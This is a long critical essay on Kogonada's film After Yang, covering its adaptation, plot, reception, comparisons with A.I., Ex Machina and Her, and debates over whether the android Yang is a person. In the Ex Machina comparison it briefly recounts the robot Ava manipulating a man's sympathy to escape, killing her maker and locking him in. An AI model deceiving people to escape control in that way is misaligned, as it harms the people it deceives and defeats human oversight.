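# How Critics and Later Writers Have Read Kogonada's After Yang as a Film About Artificial Minds

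## What is After Yang, and what happens to Yang?

*After Yang* is a 2021 American science fiction drama about a family whose android stops working. Kogonada wrote, directed and edited it. Colin Farrell and Jodie Turner-Smith play the parents, Jake and Kyra, and Justin H. Min plays Yang, the android they bought as an older brother for Mika (Malea Emma Tjandrawidjaja), their adopted Chinese daughter. The film's word for such an android is "technosapien". While looking for someone to repair Yang, Jake finds a hidden device that holds a few seconds of Yang's experience from each day, and learns from it that Yang had attachments and a past that the family didn't know about. Critics have compared the film with *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, *Ex Machina* and *Her*, and some treat those saved seconds as evidence of an inner life.

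Kogonada was born in Seoul and grew up in Indiana and Chicago. He took his pseudonym from Kogo Noda, who wrote many of the Japanese director Yasujirō Ozu's screenplays. He first became known for video essays, short films that rearrange clips from other directors' work to bring out a theme or a habit of framing. *Columbus* (2017) was his first feature and *After Yang* was his second.

### The short story

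The film adapts "Saying Goodbye to Yang," a short story by the American writer Alexander Weinstein. The bibliography in Author Wars' *Saying Goodbye to Yang* dates the story's first publication to April 2010, in the webzine *Zahir*. Most readers discovered it later, as the opening story of Weinstein's 2016 collection *Children of the New World*.

Weinstein's narrator, Jim, is an overworked father in suburban Michigan. He and his wife Kyra are white, and they bought Yang to look after Mika and teach her "Fun Facts" about China. As SuperSummary's *Saying Goodbye to Yang* recounts the plot, Yang begins slamming his head against the table at breakfast, and Jim pries open a panel in his back to shut him down. A cheap repairman and then a chain store say he can't be repaired. Jim takes home the body and Yang's voice box, which still works. In Yang's room he finds a collection of dead butterflies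 and moths and a craft project made of matchsticks. The family holds a funeral. When Mika says goodbye, Yang answers through the voice box, asking his little sister where they are going.

Kogonada's producer, Theresa Park, had suggested a different story from the book. In the Cannes Film Festival's *After Yang as seen by Kogonada*, he says he preferred this one partly because he wanted to explore "a form of loss that emerges retroactively". The father at first thinks he has a broken appliance and only later realizes he is grieving. Yang's ethnicity also interested Kogonada. In A24's *After Yang Press Notes* (2023), he recalls taking it at face value until he saw that a company had manufactured it: "He was a construct of Asianness." Before writing the script, he visited Weinstein in Michigan. According to Kogonada in Dean's *Cinematic Ingredients*, Weinstein made him tea and gave him full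 permission to make the material his own.

He used it. The largest change is the memory bank, the hidden device in Yang. Weinstein's Yang has none, Kogonada explained in Science & Film's *Director Interview*; the father simply recalls his own memories. A reader of the story therefore knows Yang through Jim and through a few objects on a desk, while the film's audience also sees through Yang's eyes. Kogonada invented Yang's earlier families as well, and a young woman named Ada, and he turned the father into something of a detective. (A24's notes also credit him with giving the narrator a name, but the narrator already had one: Publishers Weekly's *Children of the New World* calls him Jim.)

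The setting changed as well. In Weinstein's story, Americans resent Asians after a war. According to SuperSummary, the United States has invaded North Korea, and airport staff search Jim's family with suspicion. Kogonada considered filming in Detroit but then decided to leave the setting unnamed. His characters live some time after an environmental catastrophe that nobody discusses, in a world of wood, plants and nearly invisible technology. The film still refers to war in small details. PopMatters' *Kogonada’s Sci-Fi Film ‘After Yang’ Has a Sharpened Point of View* notes newspaper clippings on a bulletin board about a naval battle between the United States and China.

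### Plot

Jake runs a tea shop with few customers, and Kyra earns most of the family's money. They bought Yang "certified refurbished" from Second Siblings, a shop that, according to Zimmer's *‘After Yang’ Is All About Being Quietly Sci-Fi*, supplies companions for adopted Asian children. By the time Yang fails, Second Siblings has gone out of business, so its warranty is worthless. The manufacturer, Brothers & Sisters Incorporated, charges heavily to service a unit it did not sell to them.

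The opening credits show an online dance contest in which families in matching outfits dance in front of a camera while a voice announces how many thousands are out. Yang then becomes unresponsive. A repair shop called Quick Fix runs a costly diagnostic and finds that his core has failed. The technician recommends a replacement, though the shop could also recycle Yang or turn him into a virtual assistant. Jake has little time to decide because Yang, like other technosapiens, has a biological exterior, which will soon decompose. Kyra suggests that Mika might gain something from learning to grieve. Jake sees how upset his daughter is and keeps looking for a way to repair Yang, though at this stage he carries him from shop to shop over his shoulder, which PopMatters compares to carrying a bag of laundry.

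George, a neighbour whom Jake somewhat looks down on, sends him to a backstreet technician named Russ. Russ opens Yang up, in breach of the manufacturer's terms, and removes what he believes is a spy camera. Jake takes the part to Cleo (Sarita Choudhury), a specialist at a museum of technosapiens, who recognises it as a memory bank. Yang belongs to a rare, discontinued line. PopMatters explains that its designers had it save a few seconds of each day to see what androids would find worth keeping. Brothers & Sisters has always denied that the device exists, for fear of a privacy scandal. Russ is wrong about the part, but Kogonada told Science & Film that his suspicion of spyware "isn't to be dismissed".

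Jake puts on a pair of smart glasses and starts watching the clips, which show small moments. TheWrap's *On ‘After Yang’* lists Mika running through trees, a piece of fruit in a patch of light and a fistful of autumn leaves. A young blonde woman keeps appearing. George's daughter tells Jake that she is Ada (Haley Lu Richardson), a clone who used to visit Yang in secret while the family was at work and school. Jake is prejudiced against clones, though he thinks of himself as a liberal. Ada comes to the house and tells him about her bond with Yang. Reviewers have called it a friendship and a romance, and the film supports either description.

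Jake next tracks down Nancy, whom he takes for Yang's first owner. She too had bought him refurbished, and she returned him after five days. The Cinemaholic's *After Yang Ending, Explained* describes the three archives in Yang's memory bank, which hold the rest of his history. "Gamma" covers his years with Jake's family, "Beta" his few days with Nancy, and "Alpha" a whole earlier lifetime. In that lifetime, Yang helped a single mother bring up her child, and he was still with her when she had grown old and moved to a nursing home. There he came to know her niece, who was also named Ada and looked exactly like the Ada Jake has met. The first Ada died in a car accident. The younger Ada is her clone, and grew up believing that the dead woman was her great-aunt. Yang never told her that he had known the first Ada.

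Cleo cannot restart him. Jake and Kyra agree to give Yang to the museum, and Mika and Ada each say goodbye to his body. The parents then decide that the museum may not display Yang, but that his memories should survive and Cleo may study them. "His existence mattered," Jake tells Kyra. "And not just to us." Published summaries disagree about this outcome because each describes only part of a decision that the couple revise. PopMatters and TheWrap report that Jake donates Yang, while Bodrojan, in *Memory Bank*, writes that Jake turns the museum down.

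Yang does not wake up. Near the end, Mika delivers a eulogy in Mandarin, which the critic for Mediaversity Reviews found especially moving. She tells her father that she does not want to say goodbye, and he says he doesn't either. She then begins to sing "Glide", a song Yang taught her from the 2001 Japanese film *All About Lily Chou-Chou*. In one of Yang's memories, Ada sways to the same song at a concert.

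### The conversations

Yang speaks at length only in flashbacks, and it helps to know whose flashbacks they are. The memory bank holds clips of a few seconds, shot from Yang's position and identical at every viewing. His long talks with Jake and with Kyra are the parents' own recollections. Kogonada cuts together slightly different takes of the same lines in these scenes, because, as he told Bodrojan, a human mind has to "reinvent or reshape" a memory each time it returns to it. The shape of the picture changes too: Deep Focus Review's *After Yang* notes that Yang's clips fill a taller frame than the scenes around them. What Yang says about tea or death therefore reaches the audience through two people who have begun to miss him. (A24's notes are less definite about the tea scene and allow that Yang may be the one replaying it.)

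In one flashback, children at school have told Mika that Jake and Kyra are not her real parents. Yang takes her to an orchard and shows her a branch grafted onto another tree. He explains that grafting is an old Chinese technique and that both trees are important. He tells her that she is joined to her parents as the branch is to the trunk, so she belongs to the family tree "for real". Mika replies at once, "Then, so are you." Kogonada pairs the scene with a shot of Yang lying on a repairman's table.

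In the tea scene, Yang asks Jake why he has given his life to tea. Jake describes a documentary he saw in college, *All in This Tea*, and does an impression of the director Werner Herzog, who appears in it. He admits that he never much liked the taste, but was attracted by the search for tea and its connection to soil and weather. Yang starts to recite the history of tea in China, then stops and says he wishes tea were not just about facts for him. "I wish I felt deeper about tea," he says. He still drinks with Jake, and the liquid sloshes in a reservoir inside him. Jake also remembers asking Yang whether he was happy, and Yang replying, "I don't know if that's the question for me."

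Kyra remembers a conversation with Yang that begins with his butterfly collection, which Kogonada kept from Weinstein's story, and turns to what happens after death. Yang quotes a saying often attributed to the Chinese sage Lao Tzu, that what the caterpillar calls the end, the rest of the world calls a butterfly. But nobody has programmed him to believe in an afterlife, and he seems untroubled by the idea that nothing follows death. "There's no something without nothing," he tells her. At one point he starts an answer with "Honestly", and Kyra asks whether he can be anything else. Kogonada wrote the script without deciding the answer, and told Dean that he never wanted a "God's eye view" of Yang or to know exactly what his program was.

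In the film's most quoted exchange, after Yang has broken down, Jake asks Ada whether Yang ever wanted to be human. "That's such a human thing to ask, isn't it?" she replies, and adds that people always assume other beings would want to be like them. The line means more coming from Ada than it would from Cleo, the museum's expert, because Ada is a clone and Jake disapproves of clones. PopMatters describes her tone as slightly contemptuous. She does tell Jake that Yang used to wonder whether he was really Chinese.

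### Personhood and moral status

Arguments about the film involve two ideas, personhood and moral status. Personhood means being someone rather than something, with a life and a point of view of one's own. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that mistreating it can wrong the being itself and not only its owner. If Russ had carelessly wrecked Yang's core, Jake would have a complaint, as he would over a damaged car, but Russ would have wronged Yang as well only if Yang has moral status. A being can have moral status without being a person. Most people think it wrong to torment a cat, but few think a cat is a person.

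The plot raises questions of both personhood and moral status. Jake sets out to fix a machine and ends up asking who Yang was. Moral status comes up more practically, as other people decide whether to recycle Yang, whether to show him in a museum, and who may watch the memories he saved. Nobody in the film argues the point at length, but Kogonada has come closer to doing so in interviews. He told Science & Film that once something is "on" it has "a kind of consciousness", and that there is some significance to its being off, whether it is a human, a clone, an AI, an animal or a tree. This is a very broad claim about moral status, and it does not require Yang to be a person. Kogonada added that the idea is in the background of the film, not at its centre.

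### Release and reception

*After Yang* premiered in the Un Certain Regard section of the Cannes Film Festival on July 8, 2021. Its North American premiere was at the Sundance Film Festival on January 21, 2022, where it won the Sloan Prize, an award for films about science or technology. A24 released it in American cinemas on March 4, 2022, and Showtime began streaming it the same day.

Reviews of the film were mostly good. On Rotten Tomatoes, 89% of 238 reviews were favourable, with an average rating of 7.9 out of 10. Metacritic gives it a weighted average of 78 out of 100, based on 44 critics' reviews.

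Few people paid to see After Yang in a cinema. It opened in 24 American theatres and took an estimated $46,872 in its first weekend. Two published worldwide totals conflict, at $672,154 and $729,254. The lower figure equals the opening weekend plus $625,282 from abroad, so it seems to omit American ticket sales after that weekend, and the higher figure is probably more accurate. Budget estimates range from $9 million to $20 million. Ticket sales are a poor guide to the film's total audience because Showtime subscribers could watch it at home from the day it opened.

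## How did critics compare it with A.I., Ex Machina and Her?

Reviewers in 2021 and 2022 mostly explained *After Yang* by way of other films, and three titles came up again and again.

In *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), which Steven Spielberg took over from Stanley Kubrick, a couple whose son is gravely ill take home David, a robot boy built to love his mother. When their son recovers, the mother abandons David in a forest. He sets out to become a real boy so that she will love him back.

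In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), the head of a technology company invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote house to judge whether Ava, a robot he built, is conscious. Ava wins Caleb's sympathy and uses it to escape, killing her maker and leaving Caleb locked inside.

In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system with a voice but no body. She also comes to love hundreds of others, and finally leaves for a place where he cannot follow her.

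Brian Eggert of Deep Focus Review thinks films about artificial minds usually ask whether a machine is conscious in order to explore another subject. He reads *Ex Machina* as a film about men's power over women, and *A.I.* as one about a robot's capacity to desire and dream. He argues that Kogonada uses the question to look behind the calm face of a household robot.

### A.I. Artificial Intelligence

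The A.V. Club's *Colin Farrell explores the grief of the future* opens with the scene in Spielberg's *A.I.* in which the mother leaves David in the forest, telling him, "I'm sorry I didn't tell you about the world." The critic writes that nothing in *After Yang* is as painful, because the film is "more contemplative" and its characters' choices seem less fraught when they make them. Both films move from doubts about a machine to doubts about what makes people human, and both also deal with the difficulties of being a parent. Yang is officially neither a son nor a father, but he looks after Mika as a parent would and stands in the family photograph like a son. The critic ends by reversing the mother's apology, writing that *After Yang* is "trying its best to tell us about the world."

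The Next Picture Show, a podcast that pairs new releases with older ones, paired *After Yang* with *A.I.* and gave each film an episode. The notes to Filmspotting Network's *#320* describe both films as very sympathetic to their androids, and raise the question of whether *A.I.* really takes the "more sour view of humanity" it seems to. Filmspotting Network's *#321* compares *After Yang* to a mirror of Spielberg's film, citing their shared elements of a disrupted family, a journey and the ethics of adoption. A mirror is a good comparison because the journey is reversed. In *A.I.*, the android David looks for the mother who left him, while in *After Yang* the father does the looking after the android has stopped working.

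In the Washington Examiner's *Can technology really die?*, Daniel Ross Goodman calls After Yang "most in league with A.I." and lists more similarities between the two than any other critic. Some are slight. Both films are based on short stories and set important scenes among trees, and Min's doll-like make-up reminds Goodman of Gigolo Joe, the android Jude Law plays in Spielberg's film. His better point is that both films are sympathetic to androids and explore what they might fear or want from a life among people, while most films focus on the human fear of androids.

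Goodman then separates the two films over Pinocchio, the puppet who longs to be a real boy. David has the same wish. *After Yang* "subverts this theme almost entirely", Goodman argues, and as evidence he quotes the reply to Jake about what a human thing it is to ask whether Yang wanted to be human. (He gives the line to Cleo, though Ada speaks it.)

Other critics weren't so sure. In *After Yang finds gif-sized glimpses of life after AI death*, her review from Cannes for the British Film Institute's magazine *Sight and Sound*, Jessica Kiang finds it hard to get away from the cliché of the robot who wants to be human. Hyperallergic's *A Poignant Family Portrait in the Trappings of Sci-Fi* treats the question as open and quotes Yang's wish for "a real memory of tea in China". Kogonada has said in an interview that he loves some of the Pinocchio films but wanted to get around their plot. He said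 he never wonders whether his cat would like to be human, and that Yang's longing for an identity and a place interested him more. The tea scene supports him, because Mika is human and has no memory of tea in China either, so Yang can want one without wanting to be human.

Looper's *After Yang Review* claims that no film since *A.I.* had used a science fiction world purely as a pretext for a human story, but *Her* is an obvious exception. The critic is more persuasive about Kogonada's reversal of a familiar plot. In many films a robot gains consciousness and learns what it means to be human, but here a man learns this after losing his family's robot babysitter.

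### Ex Machina

Critics disagreed more about *Ex Machina*. Collider considered it the film closest to *After Yang* in "thematics and aesthetics", while several others called it the kind of film Kogonada had avoided making.

Collider's case is easy to accept on design, since Garland and Kogonada both keep their futures plain so that the technology doesn't overwhelm the people. Even critics who disliked the style saw the resemblance. Jacobin's *After Yang Is Another Boring Example of “Contemplative” Sci-Fi* opens with a friend of the writer making fun of the sparse, beautiful sets in recent science fiction "along Ex Machina lines". The Nashville Scene's *After Yang* places *Her* in the same future, where everyone wears high-waisted trousers and everything seems to come from Muji, the Japanese homeware chain.

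The case on theme is weaker. Collider's critic points out that *Ex Machina* was "very empathetic towards its A.I." even as it turned violent, and sees the same empathy when Jake goes through Yang's memories. But Caleb's sympathy helps Ava escape, and he suffers for it, whereas Jake's comes too late to help Yang. Collider also called the opening dance contest the best dance scene in science fiction since Oscar Isaac's disco routine in *Ex Machina*, but that praises little more than the choreography.

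LaineyGossip places *After Yang* "in the vein of Her or a less murderous Ex Machina". Its critic connects the three films through convenience, because in each of them technology has made life extraordinarily easy but left people just as puzzled about what life is for. Goodman contrasts *After Yang* more sharply with *Ex Machina*, which he groups with *The Terminator* as "dystopian terror". Filmspotting's *#864* says that *After Yang* evokes *A.I.*, *Ex Machina*, *Blade Runner* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* but, unlike those films, doesn't exploit the complications of artificial intelligence for conflict.

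When Russ pulls what he takes for a spy camera out of Yang, the film could easily become a thriller about a machine that a company has planted in a family's home. Empire thought the premise had enough dread for a whole season of *Black Mirror*, the British series about technology going wrong. Kogonada lets the suspicion fade once Cleo identifies the part, and Eggert complained that he does little with it.

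### Her

Comparisons with *Her* rest mostly on mood and setting. Leah Greenblatt (2022), in *After Yang review*, divides films about the future into chilly white ones that resemble an Apple Store and dusty ones about the apocalypse. She puts *After Yang*, for its "gentle melancholy", in a warmer and rarer group with *Her* and *I'm Your Man*, a German film about a woman who tries out a robot partner. Smash Cut Reviews groups it with *Her* and *Arrival* as science fiction that feels "closer to home" than an epic like *2001*. Kibs Reviews' *"After Yang" low-key but reflective and soulful sci-fi* (2022) goes a little further, saying that no film since the "tender" *Her* had found humanity in such unexpected places, tea included. This comparison is still about tenderness and doesn't depend on what Samantha, the A.I. in *Her*, does in the story.

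The plots have more in common than these remarks suggest. In both films, a man discovers that an artificial companion had a life that did not include him. Theodore thinks of Samantha as his until he learns, before she leaves him, that she has been talking to thousands of others. Jake thinks of Yang as something he bought for his daughter, and only after Yang breaks down does he learn about Ada and a whole lifetime with another family, which consoles him.

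*Her* and *After Yang* also differ in whom the attachment serves. Film Comment's *Film of the Week* describes Samantha as "literally made for" Theodore, and raises the question of whether there is anything wrong with a relationship that gives him exactly what he wants. That question doesn't apply to Yang and Ada, because Ada didn't buy Yang and the family who did buy him didn't know about her.

### Blade Runner and Bicentennial Man

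Kibs Reviews begins with a different film, *Bicentennial Man* (1999), in which Robin Williams plays a household robot who spends two centuries becoming human. The critic suggests that *After Yang* is that film as Kogonada might have made it, though he allows that this may be too simple. The comparison suits Yang's long service in one household after another, but it fits badly with Ada's remark that people are wrong to assume an artificial being wants to be human, since Williams's robot does want that.

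Critics mostly contrasted *After Yang* with *Blade Runner* (1982), Ridley Scott's film about a policeman who hunts escaped androids. Dylan Kai Dempsey (2022), in IonCinema's *After Yang*, calls Kogonada's film "more Yasujiro Ozu than Blade Runner", and Goodman describes Scott's as a thoughtful action film. Willmore (2022), in *Random Accessed Memories*, observes that both futures look Asian, but Scott's is grimy and lit by neon. TheWrap found a closer connection in a dying android's speech near the end of *Blade Runner*, about memories that will vanish "like tears in rain", though Yang's memories outlast him.

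### A humane counterpoint

Contrasts like these led to the idea that *After Yang* is a humane answer to frightening films about artificial minds. InDaily's *Film review* (2022) opens with relief that "at last" there is a robot who doesn't secretly long to be human and isn't "turning Westworld", like the theme-park androids who kill their guests. Hyperallergic's critic saw the same change in the scenery, which has rough linen clothes, hardly any computer screens, and lawns where an industrial wasteland would normally be. Dempsey found hope where earlier stories had been cynical. Larsen on Film (2022) judged the film "too gentle" to shame or warn anyone about relying on technology.

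Christ and Pop Culture's *Kogonada’s After Yang Imagines a Way Beyond Tech Consumerism* gives the fullest comparison of the film with dystopian science fiction. It says that *2001* and *Ex Machina* express a fear that artificial intelligence will threaten our humanity, while *Blade Runner* and *Minority Report* express a fear of police states and castes. It finds such films useful because they disturb people's comfort, and considers *After Yang* a "fruitful counterpoint" because it imagines technology that draws people closer together.

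The essay is mainly about consumerism, however. It draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that the modern age turns everything into an object of consumption. A customer in Jake's shop wants a product at once and is annoyed that he doesn't sell instant tea crystals, whereas Jake slowly finds that he can't just replace Yang with a newer model. The reading is attractive, but it values Yang largely for his effect on the humans around him, which the writer calls "a testament to the power of technology in our lives". That phrase could also describe a device without a mind, such as a pacemaker.

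Brian Tallerico, who reviewed the film from Sundance, praised its "deeply humane streak" when writing about the acting, above all Farrell's. The memory clips reminded him of *The Tree of Life*, and the film's feeling for nature reminded him of the Russian director Andrei Tarkovsky. He did not compare Yang with other screen robots, so his phrase supports the idea of a counterpoint only indirectly.

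Kindly machines were also less new to film than InDaily's "at last" implies. KQED's *‘Open the Pod Bay Door, HAL’*, on how AI became a film villain, lists friendlier examples too, including the *Star Wars* droids, Wall-E and Samantha. Yang is unusual among them mainly because his owners paid him so little attention.

### Insight or evasion?

Kiang made the most careful case against the film's gentleness. She had admired *Columbus*, in which Kogonada found poetry in a suburban bank, but she thinks that being just as wonderstruck by androids and clones, which would astonish anybody, "can feel oddly insipid". She was moved by the small things Yang had saved. Still, she writes that whenever the film puts mood ahead of insight, "it feels like a retreat." She thinks Jake's dislike of clones, for example, could lead to hard questions about souls, bodies and technology, but the film moves on to vaguer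 thoughts about love. It also leaves Yang's doubt about whether he is really Chinese unanswered.

Eggert had a similar reaction and gave the film three stars. He felt it was two-thirds of a story, because Jake makes a stirring discovery about Yang's inner life and Kogonada doesn't explore its implications. He thought the conclusion that Yang's existence "mattered" was a weak place to stop, since Yang had mattered to Mika from the start.

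The Nashville Scene's critic made nearly the opposite complaint, writing that Kogonada poses fascinating questions "only to offer the most obvious answers", as when Yang explains adoption to Mika by showing her a grafted branch. These complaints are about different scenes, and both can be right. The film is very explicit about what makes a family but vague about what anyone owes to an android or a clone.

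Others found the film dull or bloodless. Jacobin's critic called the characters "god-awful". In a review for *The Saturday Paper*, excerpted on Rotten Tomatoes, Christos Tsiolkas objected that Kogonada avoids "the messiness of desire and sexuality" and so "infantilises" the people in the film. The audience score on Rotten Tomatoes is 67%, well below the critics' score. In March 2022, one viewer who disliked the film gave "no conflict" as a reason.

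Jacobin's critic was bored, but also noticed the "distractingly luxe" rooms, with their earthenware dishes and almost empty shelves. Richard Brody gave those rooms a political meaning in *The Politics of Beauty in After Yang* (2022), for *The New Yorker*, where he wrote that the characters live in a "soft techno-fascism of petty pleasures and alluring surfaces". He seems to have thought the charm was deliberate, since he added that Kogonada "boldly, slyly renders" this techno-fascism appealing.

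Much in the film fits Brody's description, starting with the manufacturer's secrecy about the memory bank. Looper's critic took the cheerful dance contest as a metaphor for families who follow a routine set by somebody else. Hyperallergic's critic saw in Yang a comment on wealthy Westerners who hand over childcare to people from poorer countries. Russ is the only character who rages about corporate power, and PopMatters calls him a paranoiac. The film shows a society with a good deal wrong with it, but whether that amounts to criticism depends on how much a viewer distrusts the pleasant settings.

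The PopMatters review offers the best reply to the charge of blandness. Its critic finds anger under the film's calm, directed at "anthropocentric arrogance", the assumption that human beings are the measure of everything. He hears that anger in Ada's answer to Jake. He also notices that well-meaning people keep reminding Jake that Yang will decompose, or suggest that he could get some money back by recycling Yang. Even Yang's good nature is uncomfortable, because his patience comes across as friendliness rather than servility, which is what a firm selling servants to well-off families would want.

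Still, PopMatters gave the film only six out of ten, and its critic says it "never delves into issues of sentience, liberty, and slavery." Kiang also finds this missing, but the PopMatters critic, unlike Kiang, thinks the film's discomfort is just about enough without it. Looper called *After Yang* the best film of 2022 so far but conceded that its gentle approach blunts its social commentary. InDaily's critic was happy with the film's imprecise answers because they let people imagine living with androids without terror.

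The film's quietness suits its small cruelties. The people who suggest recycling Yang are polite, and a louder film would have made them villains and so excused everyone else. But Kiang's objection holds on the larger question of what people owe a being like Yang, and the older films help to show why. In each of them, a machine wants something that a human doesn't want to give. David in *A.I.* wants a mother who has chosen her own son over him, Ava in *Ex Machina* wants to get out of a locked house, and Samantha in *Her* wants to leave a man who loves her. Yang breaks down before he can ask for anything like that, so being good to him takes some of Jake and Kyra's money and time. If he had asked, while he still worked, to go and live with Ada, they would have had to decide whether he was theirs to keep.

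## Does the film show that Yang is a person?

Critics who consider Yang a person rely mostly on his memory bank. He could save only a few seconds of each day, so something in him had to choose which ones. Chi-Tsung Chang, a film scholar, explains in *After Yang, Comes Asian Futurity?* (2023) that Cleo's museum studies such recordings to learn what a robot "deems important enough to remember". If Yang kept some moments and not others, presumably some mattered to him. That would give him a point of view, which is most of what people mean by calling someone a person.

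What Yang chose to record makes this more convincing. Anyone would expect a machine that looks after Mika to record her, but Yang also kept memories of shadows on a porch and the back of Ada's head. The memories of Ada are especially important because Yang was not bought to have a girlfriend, or even a friend. In The Playlist's *Kogonada Talks His Gorgeous New Sci-Fi Film ‘After Yang’*, Kogonada says he wanted the memories to include a relationship that was "not part of his programming, or what he was designed to do". TheWrap's critic adds that Yang had lost people in his earlier households, so even death was not foreign to him.

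In Film Daze's *‘After Yang’ Review*, Caroline Tsai draws the boldest conclusion, that Yang is a real person, "functionally, even if not literally". She finds his personhood hard to deny when he "loves and is loved so deeply". But children love toys too, so Mika's devotion is weak evidence that Yang is a person. Tsai also notices that Kogonada has the human characters talk in "strange, affected monotones", which is part of the reason Yang seems more human by comparison.

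Pat Brown, in Slant's *After Yang Review*, lists the "traditional hallmarks of sapience" that Yang displays. Yang questions himself, feels a brother's affection for Mika and is perhaps in love. Brown thinks the answer is obvious as soon as Jake starts investigating, and is impatient with him for taking so long. Bodrojan likewise writes that Kogonada "never questions the validity of Yang's soul". If they are right, Kogonada uses the memory bank to persuade Jake and expects the audience to need less persuading.

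Take One's critic thinks the film works by making viewers attached to Yang's "synthetic" memory, not by offering a philosophical argument. The critic then argues that, since the present cannot truly exist, a person's consciousness is "defined by their collection of memories". This goes too far, because a photo album is a collection of memories but isn't conscious, and someone with severe amnesia still is. Memory may explain what makes Yang the same individual in three different households, but he could have stored all of it without feeling anything.

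In *Study on Possibilities of Mnemonic Alliance and Posthuman Community in After Yang*, Daejoong Kim gives more weight to what Yang does with his memories. Kim calls Yang "autopoietic", a biological term for a system that makes and maintains itself, and sees creativity and mourning in Yang's recordings. The term fits Yang's memories better than his body, which will decompose unless somebody preserves it.

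### Weak points in the argument

Choosing clips may have been one of Yang's functions. The Brooklyn Rail's *Digital Recall* (2023) calls the clips a "kaleidoscopic makeshift consciousness" and describes Yang as recording against factory regulations, which would make the recordings his own idea. Chang, however, writes that robots record selectively because their memory banks have limited space, which suggests that choosing was part of the design. Phones can already pick out the best holiday pictures without having any feelings about the holiday. Selection therefore shows only that Yang had some way of choosing. To conclude that he is a person, a viewer needs to see choices that no designer had a reason to build in.

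His attachment to Ada looks like such a choice, though this is uncertain. Chang points out that Yang may not have been able to open the archives of his earlier lives, which his system had compressed to save space. If he could, he sought out a young woman who looked like someone he had lost, and kept quiet about it for her sake or his own. If he couldn't, he may never have grieved over the loss, even though it was recorded in his files.

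The film's presentation of the clips also shapes how the audience responds to them. In *Yes, his existence mattered*, Kishore Kalaichalvan analyses the first long run of clips, which lasts about two minutes and has soft lighting and a piano score. He writes that each shot on its own could come from a detached observer, but that the shots seem tender because of their order and because the audience already knows that Yang found them memorable. Kalaichalvan compares this with the Soviet director Vsevolod Pudovkin's idea of montage, in which a film-maker deliberately guides spectators' thoughts and associations.

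The film may guide Kalaichalvan's reading in the same way. He compares two shots of the family portrait. The opening shot has an empty space on the right until Yang steps into it, while the clip Yang recorded has Jake, Kyra and Mika in the middle. Kalaichalvan concludes that Yang saw himself as an outsider who would spoil the balance. But Yang was behind the camera, and most people taking a family photograph put the family in the middle.

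Kogonada has given two accounts of how he chose the clips. In /Film's *After Yang's Colin Farrell And Director Kogonada On The Beauty Of Ordinary*, he says he "just knew" that Yang valued everyday things. In The Film Stage's *Kogonada on After Yang, Pursuing the Ineffable*, he adds that he was also thinking about Jake, the tired father, and what would "awaken him" to the life he was missing. So the clips show what Yang cared about, but Kogonada also chose them for their effect on Jake.

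Yang's face is persuasive too, and it belongs to a human actor, Justin H. Min. In Starburst's *Kogonada & Justin H. Min*, Min told Laura Potier that he had asked Kogonada how much of a robot Yang should be, and Kogonada replied, "What do you think?" Min invented off-screen memories with each member of the family so that the affection in the flashbacks would feel real. Kogonada had cast him because he auditioned as a "dedicated older brother" and not as a robot.

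The long conversations are weaker evidence than the clips because they are memories of Jake and Kyra, who are grieving. Kalaichalvan notices that in the tea scene Jake is in focus whenever he speaks, while Yang is often blurred or half hidden, even though the memory is about him. Chang describes how Kyra's memory of discussing death with Yang ends twice. Yang says both times that there is no something without nothing, but tears run down his cheeks in only one version. Those tears would be the film's plainest sign that Yang has feelings, and Kogonada doesn't indicate whether he shed them.

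Yang's own testimony is also hard to use as evidence. When Jake asks whether he is happy, Yang doubts that it's the question for him. He could mean that he has no feelings, or that "happy" is the wrong word for the ones he has. The manufacturer could also have supplied the answer. Kyra raises this problem when she asks Yang whether it makes him sad that he may be programmed to accept his own end. If he is, his calm is evidence of what his programmers intended. His wish to feel something about tea is harder to explain as programming, because a machine built to recite facts about China could do so without finding them unsatisfying.

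Kogonada hasn't settled the question in interviews. "I don't know Yang, I don't fully understand," he told /Film. The film gives viewers good reasons to treat Yang as a person, but it can't rule out that he is just a machine designed very well to act as an older brother.

### What Ada's reply changes

TheWrap's critic thinks most viewers are asking the wrong question, and argues that Kogonada is interested in the technosapien for his own sake. On this reading, the film's question is "What does it mean to be artificially intelligent?" That includes what it means to simulate a culture you have never experienced, and to have a human form while knowing that humans will never accept you as one of them. Filmmakers usually use artificial minds as a contrast to explore what it means to be human.

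Ada supports this reading when Jake asks whether Yang wanted to be human and she calls that a human thing to ask. Jake means the question kindly, but he assumes that being human is the best thing Yang could have hoped for. TheWrap's critic takes her answer as a reply to the whole genre, in which people make something they don't understand and then expect it to envy or attack them. Kogonada, who wanted to avoid the Pinocchio plot, told The Playlist that there was a "real acceptance" of what Yang is.

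Kalaichalvan disagrees, because he thinks the tea scene shows Yang's desire to experience life as humans do. Ada is also describing a friend who may not have told her everything. Her reply is still a problem for critics who want to prove that Yang is a person. Brotherly affection, self-doubt and romance make him resemble a human, but a technosapien could lack all of them and still have a life of its own. They may be the only signs that a human would recognise, and TheWrap's critic settles on the word "humanity" for what the memories reveal.

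Kogonada's account of Jake avoids this problem. In MEL Magazine's *Kogonada Is Totally Fine with Never Finding Truth*, the interviewer asks why the life of a "non-person" should come to matter to Jake. Kogonada talks about having empathy for "otherness that isn't represented in you", which he calls a step in one's own humanity. He doesn't say that Yang turns out to be like Jake.

### Care without proof

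*After Yang and Posthumanist Care* (2024), an essay in the health humanities journal Synapsis, focuses on the care that passes between Yang and the family more than on what Yang is. Yang cared for the family for years, and every night he and Mika crept into the kitchen so that he could fetch her a glass of water. After he breaks down, the family cares for him, and Jake talks about him as a parent talks about a sick child: "He's not doing so well right now, health-wise." When the repair shop gives up on Yang, Jake says he will get a second opinion.

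The essayist reads the search for a repair as a series of medical appointments, most of them bad. At Quick Fix, the salesman never uses Yang's name and offers Jake $1,000 off a newer model if he recycles this one. Russ's back room looks like a cross between a chop shop and an operating theatre, with a steel retractor holding Yang's chest open. The museum displays skinless technosapiens, which remind the essayist of Body Worlds, the touring exhibition of preserved human corpses. Investigators found that many of the bodies in such shows lacked proof of consent, and nearly all of them came from China.

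The family's care for Yang doesn't depend on proof that he is conscious. Jake looks for a second opinion without first settling whether Yang has a mind, just as people sit with a patient who can't respond without first asking for proof of consciousness. This reading is attractive because it doesn't need evidence about Yang's inner life, which may never improve. Its weakness is that people also care for gardens and old cars. Care can show that Yang mattered to the family, but moral status would mean that he mattered for his own sake, whether or not they cared.

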